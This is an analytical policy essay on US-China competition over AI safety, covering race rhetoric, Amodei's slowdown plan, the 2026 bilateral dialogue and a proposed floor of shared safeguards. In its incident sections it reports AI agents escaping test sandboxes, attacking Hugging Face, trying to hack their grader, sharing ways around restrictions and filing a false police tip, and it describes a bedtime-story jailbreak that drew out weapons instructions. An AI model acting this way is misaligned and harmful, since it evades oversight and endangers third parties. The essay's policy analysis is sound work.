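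Ó hÉigeartaigh, who later co-led the World Internet Conference assessment, took a harder line in a 2025 paper. Its central claim, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), is that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and Ó hÉigeartaigh found the stronger versions of the story almost entirely in the West, often among people who stood to profit from it. The real race to build AI that matches humans was between companies based mainly in the United States. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold, even if it is not racing now.

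Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, gives evidence for this view. China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy does not mention human-level AI or superintelligence, and the government has not pooled the country's computing power to try to build either. However, China Media Project points out that the Chinese government's 2017 AI plan put international standing first among the technology's benefits. In 2018 Xi Jinping called AI a "strategic lever" in global technological competition. China clearly competes for leadership in AI, but the evidence that its government is racing towards superintelligence is much weaker.

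American companies and officials were using the race argument long before anyone graded Chinese safeguards. According to Transformer, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators in 2018 that restricting American innovation would let Chinese companies pull ahead. The Biden administration imposed sweeping chip controls in October 2022, 11 months before Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, so a comparison of frameworks cannot have prompted the controls. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing before release, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI".

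*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which officials and companies cite national security to argue against rules at home and binding rules abroad. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) describes how President Trump cancelled basic safety reporting requirements soon after taking office. The White House later published an AI plan called "Winning the Race".

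None of these arguments depended on a ranking, and there appears to be no documented case of a ranking leading a government to tighten chip controls, ban a model or relax its own rules. More than ten countries have restricted DeepSeek, but a government can do that over privacy or espionage without considering safeguards against catastrophe. The evidence that rankings improve safety is also weak. Tencent announced Hy4 and its system card within weeks of SemiAnalysis's count of missing safety results, but the card is 81 pages long and includes outside tests, so work on it probably began before the count was published.

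Some evidence suggests that race rhetoric itself does harm. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a meeting in Shanghai when the White House plan came out. A Chinese participant said there that the plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for guardrails. This is one person's remark, but it describes the last step of the process.

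### Amodei's plan and Beijing's answer

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for the AI industry to slow down. His first reason, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors. His second was the summer's attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded them. He worried that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

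The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. Each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, a step Anthropic committed to on its own. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

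In the same essay, Amodei asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (Global Times, 2026) quotes his prediction that the measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

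Amodei's main evidence for slowing down was thus an American failure, and he mentioned similar, less severe incidents at Anthropic. He justified the chip controls by saying that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. That is an argument about political power, and it would still apply if DeepSeek scored perfectly on every safety test. Chhabra (2025) had already argued this way in Senate testimony for Anthropic, calling chips the most significant controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap.

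Beijing replied to the Anthropic CEO's essay within two days. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). A Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who has also warned about cross-border AI risks, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

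The quoted replies attacked the restrictions and Anthropic's motives but did not dispute any test result. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, speaking to the Associated Press, asked what cooperation would look like if the United States wants China to cooperate on safety while limiting its computing power. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to refuse any slowdown that would keep it permanently in second place, but proposes threatening China's trade until it accepts a mutual deal.

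The objection is right that Chinese officials and state media treated safety talk as containment. But they were responding to a safety plan that openly included measures to hold China back. A published list of missing safeguards might not provoke the same response.

Rivalry also shaped how far Americans were willing to slow down. Trump played down calls to intervene, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legal speed limits on AI that improves itself but rejected a full pause, partly to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first.

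Amodei prefers the phrase "race to the top", in which one company's good practice puts pressure on others. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then take more interest in it. This is a more constructive use of leading practice than a national ranking. But recruits and customers probably put less pressure on Chinese developers than on American ones, and since September 2025 Anthropic has refused to serve companies with majority Chinese ownership. Chinese developers can still learn from what Anthropic publishes.

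### The distillation advisory and the House report

A few days before Amodei's essay, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from Claude and GPT through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless and said many AI companies used the method, ABC News reports.

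The accusation is about taking American capabilities, so it mainly concerns rivalry. The agencies could have made it a safety argument, because a developer that copies a model's skills does not automatically copy the filters and monitoring around it. They would have had to test the resulting model and show that it was less safe.

One of the more specific charges also looks doubtful. In July, White House technology director Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly using Anthropic's know-how to build Kimi K3. Khalid (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances*, notes that Moonshot released K3 15 days after Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5, too little time to collect the data and train such a large model. The administration has published no proof. Still, Fable 5 had been briefly available in June, and the dates do not rule out distillation from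 older Claude models.

In November, the Republican chairs of two House committees found that companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash were adopting Chinese open-weight models, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet. They warned that removing the models later would take years, and recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and building up American alternatives.

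The warning about removal concerns dependence, so it would apply even if the models had excellent safeguards. The proposed ban is based on country of origin, so a Chinese developer could not avoid it by improving its safeguards, while a poorly protected American model could stay in use. Results like CAISI's for GLM-5.2 would instead support banning any model that fails a given test from sensitive systems, whoever made it.

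### American incidents and the "virtuous" West

Safeguards were the subject of a dispute in October. Li Yang, a China Daily columnist, was answering a Guardian article that, in Li's account, credited American AI with safeguards and good intentions that Chinese AI lacked. China Daily's *Dividing AI into 'virtuous' West, 'sinister' others risky algorithm* (2026) lists several incidents in reply:

- OpenAI's models broke out of a test and compromised part of Hugging Face's systems.
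- Claude sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about a murder.
- Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real companies during security testing.
- Meta's Muse Spark exploited a flaw in another company's service.
- Microsoft's Copilot reportedly had a flaw that could leak data.

Khalid also describes an earlier case in which OpenAI agents posted about 18,000 times on a disused German wiki, sharing ways around their restrictions. Neither that incident nor the attack on Hugging Face involved a Chinese model.

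These incidents show that American models are not safe just because they are American. They also suggest that leading practice is not a sufficient standard, since they involved all three of the best-graded companies. An assessor who uses Anthropic's policies to criticize DeepSeek should also cite Claude's failures.

The list does not show that Chinese models are safer. Some of these incidents are known because the American companies tested their models and disclosed what went wrong. A simple count would favour a developer that ran no trials and reported no incidents over one that ran 100,000 trials and reported ten. Moonshot's Kimi K3 also got around a testing sandbox, so escaping controls is not just an American problem. The Copilot flaw is a security weakness in a product and gives little evidence about whether the model itself tried to evade control.

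A model and its user can also come from different countries. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a suspected Chinese state-linked group had used Claude to automate spying on about 30 organisations. Khalid points out that Anthropic itself caught the operation, and that screening models by country of origin would not have stopped it. Rules on what companies must detect, record and report might have stopped it.

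### The case for publishing the gaps

A finding can be true even if a rival uses it. In late 2025, China Media Project tried an old trick on several chatbots, asking for dangerous instructions in the form of a grandmother's bedtime story. It reported that DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max gave accurate instructions for making anthrax, cyanide and explosives. OpenAI had fixed the weakness long before, and it closed the researchers' accounts after they tried one such prompt.

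This was a small test of models that have since been replaced, and the researchers judged the accuracy of the answers themselves. But DeepSeek's own technical papers support the finding, reporting a jailbreak rate up to three times that of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. Whether a senator quotes these figures to support chip controls has no bearing on their accuracy. Withholding them would not protect anyone, because attackers can try the trick themselves, while hospitals and businesses that use the model would not know about the weakness.

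Withholding safety results would also do little to calm the race. Companies and politicians made the race argument for years without safety data, and without such data they would have only nationality to base it on. Published results at least let a Chinese developer show that it has improved. The Chinese government also has a commercial interest in showing that the country's AI is safe. An official commentary on a Chinese AI safety framework described winning international trust in safety as a foundation for expanding Chinese AI abroad.

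The objection applies more to careless conclusions drawn from test results than to publishing the results. A finding that DeepSeek's refusals failed a test gives DeepSeek a reason to improve them and its customers a reason to add protection, but it gives American companies no reason to test less. A commentary on interest.co.nz argues that governments can correct an overly strict rule but may not be able to undo the consequences of releasing a powerful system without adequate safeguards. That argument applies whichever country releases the system.

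### Making comparisons harder to misuse

The simplest remedy is to test every developer's models in the same way and under the same conditions, unlike CAISI's uneven comparison of GLM-5.2 with American models. A fairer series would test each company's service as customers receive it, and test every open-weight model again after retraining it as an attacker might. It would include xAI, Meta and Mistral, so that readers could see weak results from Western companies too. Anthropic has offered outside evaluators employee-like access, which could extend the comparison to unreleased models. A Chinese laboratory would probably refuse an American evaluator such access, and Anthropic would be unlikely to welcome a Chinese state institute, but evaluators in each country could follow the same written procedure.

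If American and Chinese researchers wrote the criteria together, the results would be harder to dismiss as an American weapon. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) reports that they already collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries, including on AI safety. China passed Britain in 2017 as the largest source of collaborators for American researchers. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) adds that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on preventing accidental nuclear detonations during their rivalry. In joint work on the criteria, each side may try to remove the tests its own companies would fail, so assessors should be free to publish additional tests, provided they label them as their own.

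Scoring each safeguard separately would also give less support to claims about whole countries. An assessor could report which developers publish capability thresholds, which test whether their models can help with biological weapons, and which check whether retraining removes a model's refusals. Z.ai and Mistral would then appear together in the list of companies without a published framework, and readers could see what each needed to do. Journalists could still calculate national averages, as anyone can from the AI Safety Index, but the assessor would not provide them.

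Developers should see results before the public does. Security researchers work this way when they report a software flaw privately and give the company time to repair it. DeepSeek might need only 30 days to correct a testing error or block a jailbreak in a chatbot service. The developer could respond to the results but not veto their publication, and American companies would get the same deadline. Notice is most useful before an open-weight release, when Z.ai could still hold the weights back. Once the weights are public, Z.ai cannot repair the copies people have downloaded, so the assessor should warn users sooner and leave out any details that would help an attacker.

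## The 2026 US–China dialogue and the prospects for a common floor

An assessor can compare developers without any government's permission, but only the US and Chinese governments can make Anthropic and DeepSeek meet the same minimum standard for catastrophic risk. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026. They agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other about serious incidents, but they have not publicly agreed on any safeguards that developers must have.

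### From Beijing to Washington

The United States and China had held official talks on AI before 2026. Fudan University's AI governance centre traces the dialogue to a meeting between Xi and President Joe Biden in San Francisco in November 2023. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, but no regular series of talks followed.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the May 2026 Beijing summit covers aircraft, beef, soybeans and rare earths, but not AI. A few days after Trump left, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Washington did not dispute this. According to The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026), Guo was confirming earlier remarks by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

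The exceptional hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model had given both governments a new reason to talk. In DigiChina's collection of expert views, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute says Chinese officials first treated Mythos as American hype or a pretext for restricting China's access. She says they then began to worry that American companies could build powerful hacking tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese telecoms and infrastructure exposed.

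*US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) reports that Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng met on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York, joined by US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. China's Commerce Ministry later said that this round of trade talks had included the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials with direct access to both presidents are therefore discussing AI, but it shares an agenda with tariffs and rare earths, so a trade dispute could interrupt the safety talks. The officials named in these reports work on economics, and none comes from an institute that tests models.

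Trump seemed to rule out new safeguards just before he received Xi at the White House on 24 September. According to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026), he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", said China felt the same way, and added "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Xi did not seem to agree, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that he used the summit to call for AI safeguards.

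### Two accounts of the September agreement

The White House announced the results late on 25 September, and Chinese state media followed the next day. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet. The Chinese version appears in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) compares the two versions.

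| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November | In November |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For AI-related incidents |
| Threshold for an incident | None published | None published |
| Checks before release and human authority over decisions | Expected topics, according to Bessent | Not listed |

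The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese government kept writing "AI". The difference may be only branding, but it could give an official a way to avoid an embarrassing report. If an ordinary coding agent broke into a hospital's network, the official could argue that the channel did not cover the incident, because few people would call such an agent superintelligent.

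Neither government has said who will staff the channel or what the other side must do after an alert. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, writes that it is also unclear what kind of notice each would give. Staffing matters because calls on earlier hotlines between the two countries have gone unanswered. In February 2023, for example, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

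ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) describes the one-page Chinese statement as light on details and reports that the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to keep the relationship stable beyond the two leaders' personal diplomacy.

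On 29 September, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because doing so would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

### The November exchange

Bessent gave the fullest description of the American agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to share their methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of the technology. He said the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. Sharing methods would not oblige anyone to adopt them, but it was the closest either government had come to discussing particular safeguards.

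Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Trump told NBC that both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he told the Asia-Pacific summit that he opposed global regulation that could stifle the technology. Xi asked for coordination to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, but the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting described no agreed safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

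Bessent claimed a more definite result a day later. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said both sides had agreed not to launch a major military operation without human involvement. That would go further than Biden and Xi did in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it concerns armed forces and would not change what Z.ai or OpenAI must do before releasing a model.

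Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the AI dialogue in November. Officials may have met privately, or the two governments may count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange. In either case, no incident threshold or agreed safeguard has become public.

Three days before Trump and Xi met, the US government tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the dispute over chips remained unresolved after the meeting. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

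### What the talks should seek

Some people want binding limits. The Chinese and Western scientists who signed the London statement on red lines asked for a "legal compact" because they considered voluntary commitments insufficient. Salib wants the US and China to agree to slow down together, under a deal that relies on trade threats. Companies that have weakened their promises to pause usually justify it by pointing to competitors who might continue, and a law in both countries would remove that excuse. But a binding limit needs an agreed way to measure whether a model exceeds it, and Beijing is unlikely to accept a limit that keeps China permanently behind.

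Paul Triolo, also of the Asia Society Policy Institute, makes a less ambitious proposal in DigiChina. He argues that the response to Mythos should include guardrails, crisis channels and defensive cooperation, not only more export controls. He also suggests that Washington consider bringing China under a "protective umbrella" for defensive uses. This could mean telling Chinese engineers about a dangerous flaw in shared software before attackers find it. The United States would benefit too, because attacks through shared software can spread from one country to another. However, Chinese intelligence agencies could use the same information to attack anyone who had not yet fixed the flaw.

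According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thinks cooperation might start even smaller, with the exchange of non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hinder even that. Testing methods are a natural candidate because two evaluators can compare how they measure a model's skill in biology without agreeing on how much skill is too much. But such exchanges can continue for years without affecting a release, since Company B from the earlier example could get an alarming result from an excellent shared test and still publish its weights.

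Others doubt that the talks should produce an agreement. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, supports dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. Bessent himself told CNBC that American laboratories' technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A lead can help defenders find flaws first, but it does not stop people from misusing model weights that are already public.

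China has sceptics too. Asia Times (2026) reports that state media and commentators said Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race, and that they expected it to tighten its controls on Chinese AI development further. The November chip restrictions will have strengthened their suspicion, which is a reason to begin with measures that protect both countries, whichever is ahead.

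### A candidate floor

The following items are an illustration of what such measures could look like. Neither government has proposed this text.

1. **Weapons test:** Before releasing a frontier model, the developer tests how much it could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. It uses a version without refusals and a procedure that both governments have approved.
2. **Halt condition:** Before the test, the developer states in writing what result would stop the release, and it keeps to that statement.
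3. **Incident notice:** A government alerts the other within 24 hours of learning that a model run by one of its companies has entered computer systems in the other country without permission.
4. **Protected weights:** Until release, the developer guards the model's weights against theft.
5. **Human approval:** A person must approve before an AI system trains a successor or copies itself onto new machines.

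#### Testing for help with weapons

Both governments have a strong interest in this item because neither could keep an epidemic out. Bessent has named testing before release as a topic, and China's governance framework warns that AI could spread knowledge of biological weapons. Both countries already have evaluators, such as CAISI in the United States and Shanghai AI Laboratory in China.

The evaluators could check each other's methods without exposing secrets by starting with models that anyone can download. Suppose both run the approved test on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. If the Americans score a model at 60 out of 100 and the Chinese at 62, their methods probably agree. If the Chinese score it at 30, the two teams can look for the reason because they have the same weights. Once the scores match, each evaluator could test its own country's unreleased models and tell the other only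 whether the result was above or below an agreed threshold. The test should use stand-in tasks because a detailed weapons exam would be dangerous to share.

An evaluator could still be honest about the public models and lie about a secret one. A digital fingerprint would help when a model's weights are released openly. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the model's file, and it changes if even one weight changes. The developer gives the fingerprint of the tested model to both evaluators before release. When the weights are released, the foreign evaluator computes the fingerprint of the download to confirm that it is the same model, then repeats the test to check whether the original was good.

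Open release therefore makes the test easier to verify but a failure harder to correct. The Americans could recheck Z.ai's result within days, but the Chinese could not recheck a result for a closed model from Anthropic. Chinese negotiators might reasonably ask for something in return, such as a test by an evaluator in a third country. Britain's AI Security Institute is one possibility, since it has already tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, though Beijing may not see a close American ally as neutral.

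#### A halt condition

A stated halt condition would have stopped company B if B had set it low enough. It would also be less burdensome than a general pause in AI development. A developer could continue its other research while withholding one model until that model had adequate safeguards, so neither government would have to monitor how much computing power the other was using.

The United States has much to gain from Chinese participation. Suppose an American company finds in January that its new model gives real help with making a biological weapon, and keeps the model behind filters and monitoring. If Chinese developers are seven months behind, the average lag that Epoch AI found, one of them could release the weights of a similar model in August. The American company's precautions would then have delayed open access to this capability by seven months. A halt condition in both countries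 could make the delay much longer.

China's interest is weaker, although its population would face the same danger. A closed service that reaches the line can often stay on the market with better filters, but an open-weight developer may have to withhold its weights. Many Chinese companies depend on open release to win foreign customers, so the item would hurt them more. A developer could limit its losses by filtering its training data or releasing only a weaker model. Washington could also offer the kind of defensive help that Triolo describes, which would give Beijing something in return for its companies' restraint.

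A company can easily show that it has stated a condition by publishing it, but checking that the company kept to it requires the test result, so this item depends on the previous one. The line should also be absolute, because if developers could release anything no more dangerous than what is already available, one careless release anywhere would lower the standard for everyone.

#### Notice of incidents

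This item is closest to what the two governments have already agreed. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the governments still lack shared criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of how to respond. Without these, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

Suppose an American company's agent escapes a test and enters the network of a Chinese power company. Engineers there see an intrusion from American servers and cannot tell whether it is a runaway program or a spying operation. If the White House calls within hours and provides the agent's addresses and methods, the engineers can block it even if Beijing doubts that the escape was an accident. This matters because a government could use the channel to disguise a deliberate attack. A notice should therefore always include technical details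 that help the recipient defend itself.

A threshold based on cross-border harm would exclude most embarrassing failures. Kimi K3's escape from a testing sandbox in Britain would not count if the model never reached an outside system. The attack on Hugging Face would count only if it affected systems in China. Governments are more likely to accept a reporting duty if they don't have to tell a rival about every domestic mistake.

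A bilateral channel does not cover third countries affected by an AI failure. OpenAI has disclosed that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients. A US–China agreement would not have required anyone to tell Australia about the incident.

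Open-weight models create a different problem, because Moonshot may never learn what a stranger does with a downloaded copy of Kimi K3. The duty would have to cover whoever can see the incident, such as a cloud company that hosts the copy or a government evaluator. Moonshot could still help by explaining how the model works and which defences are likely to be effective.

#### Protected weights and human approval

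The United States and China only partly share an interest in protecting model weights, because each government may hope to copy the other's models. A realistic agreement would therefore cover theft by private groups but not state espionage. It should also exclude thefts from the channel for reporting incidents, since Washington is unlikely to report a stolen model to the government it suspects of stealing it.

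Verification is hardest here because a full description of a company's defences would help a thief. An auditor in each country could check companies against a shared list of controls and disclose only whether they passed. This could follow the international accreditation system behind ISO/IEC 42001, though a foreign government would largely have to trust the auditor's verdict. For open-weight models, the duty applies only before release.

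Both presidents have endorsed human control in general terms, and the first of the Beijing red lines already forbids AI systems to copy or improve themselves without human approval. The two countries might therefore agree easily on the principle. But companies could satisfy a weak version of the requirement by having an employee click "approve" hundreds of times a day without reading anything. A domestic inspector could find unauthorised training runs by comparing approval records with logs of computing use, but would not want to show those logs to a foreign rival. The requirement offers little protection once a model has been downloaded, because the user can remove the approval step.

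The incident notice and the weapons test are the best places to start. The governments have already agreed to a channel, and evaluators can practise on public models without revealing secrets. The halt condition would reduce the danger most, but Chinese companies would have to do more than American ones to meet it, so it will probably need a political bargain. Protection of weights and human approval are worth requiring at home even if neither country can check the other closely.

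### The G20 and the United Nations

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a broader agreement on 30 November. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Disclosure and independent checks overlap with the candidate floor, but the proposal does not yet include a test or threshold.

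The G20's membership suits this purpose. It includes the United States and China, as well as France, South Korea and Canada, where Mistral, Naver and Cohere are based. Australia is also a member, so a group-wide duty to report incidents would cover a case like the Medicare intrusion. The United Arab Emirates, where G42 is based, is not a member and would need an invitation.

American opposition is the main obstacle to the compact. Stan reports that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. Because the G20 works by consensus, Washington could block the compact or reduce it to general principles. Burnham might do better to present incident reporting as an extension of the channel that Trump has already accepted. Many countries would also need help to take part, since only six of the 24 that the World Internet Conference assessed had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and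 near misses.

Beijing prefers to work through the United Nations. Two days after the September agreement, Guo said China valued the UN's central role in governing AI and was also willing to continue talks with Washington, according to Xinhua. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance can give countries without frontier developers a fuller say than bilateral talks or the G20 can about risks that reach them through downloaded models. But the forum is too large to be well suited to negotiating test procedures, and Kratsios has rejected anything that looks like "a globalist scheme of control".

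The United States and China could settle the notice and testing procedures between themselves and then open them to others. The G20 could extend the notices to its members, and the UN could pass warnings to countries that have no evaluator of their own. This would give the two powers a large share in writing the rules, which other governments may resent. But a floor without either of them would leave out most frontier developers.

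### What nuclear safety offers as a model

Nuclear power shows how countries can combine a modest treaty with more demanding peer review. The Convention on Nuclear Safety took effect in 1996, and both the United States and China have joined it. Members accept general principles for civil nuclear plants, such as keeping the regulator separate from those who promote nuclear energy. The convention sets few technical limits and has no penalties. Instead, each country reports on the safety of its plants. Other members read the report, send questions and discuss the answers in confidence at a review meeting, normally held every three years.

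The industry itself carries out the more thorough inspections. Operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster. It sends engineers from other operators to a plant to watch the staff work and compare what they see with best practice elsewhere. The engineers report their findings to the operator in confidence. This lets the plant's managers admit weaknesses without giving critics evidence, but the public cannot easily tell whether they fixed them.

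Another treaty, adopted five months after the Chernobyl disaster, requires a state to give notice of a nuclear accident if radioactive material could cross a border and affect safety in another country. The Soviet government had publicly acknowledged Chernobyl only after Swedish instruments detected the radiation. An AI channel could apply the same principle to accidents that could harm computer systems in other countries. Prompt notice from the developer's government is more important for AI than for nuclear accidents, because the victims of a runaway agent may not know where it came from.

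Peer review would be harder to copy. A nuclear operator in Guangdong does not compete for customers with one in Georgia, so their engineers can speak fairly openly. OpenAI and Moonshot compete for some of the same customers, and a visiting engineer could learn a training method worth billions of dollars. Reviewers would therefore have to come from government evaluators or from countries without a leading laboratory. They could examine how a company tests models and handles incidents without seeing its weights or training code.

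The nuclear system also has failures that negotiators should remember. Japan belonged to the convention and its operators to the association, but the Fukushima plant was still badly unprepared for the 2011 tsunami. Switzerland later proposed an amendment to strengthen the convention's safety requirements for new and existing plants. Members could not agree on it, and in 2015 they adopted a non-binding declaration instead. A modest AI treaty could likewise remain modest for decades, so if Washington and Beijing want a halt condition in the floor, they should not assume they can easily add it later.
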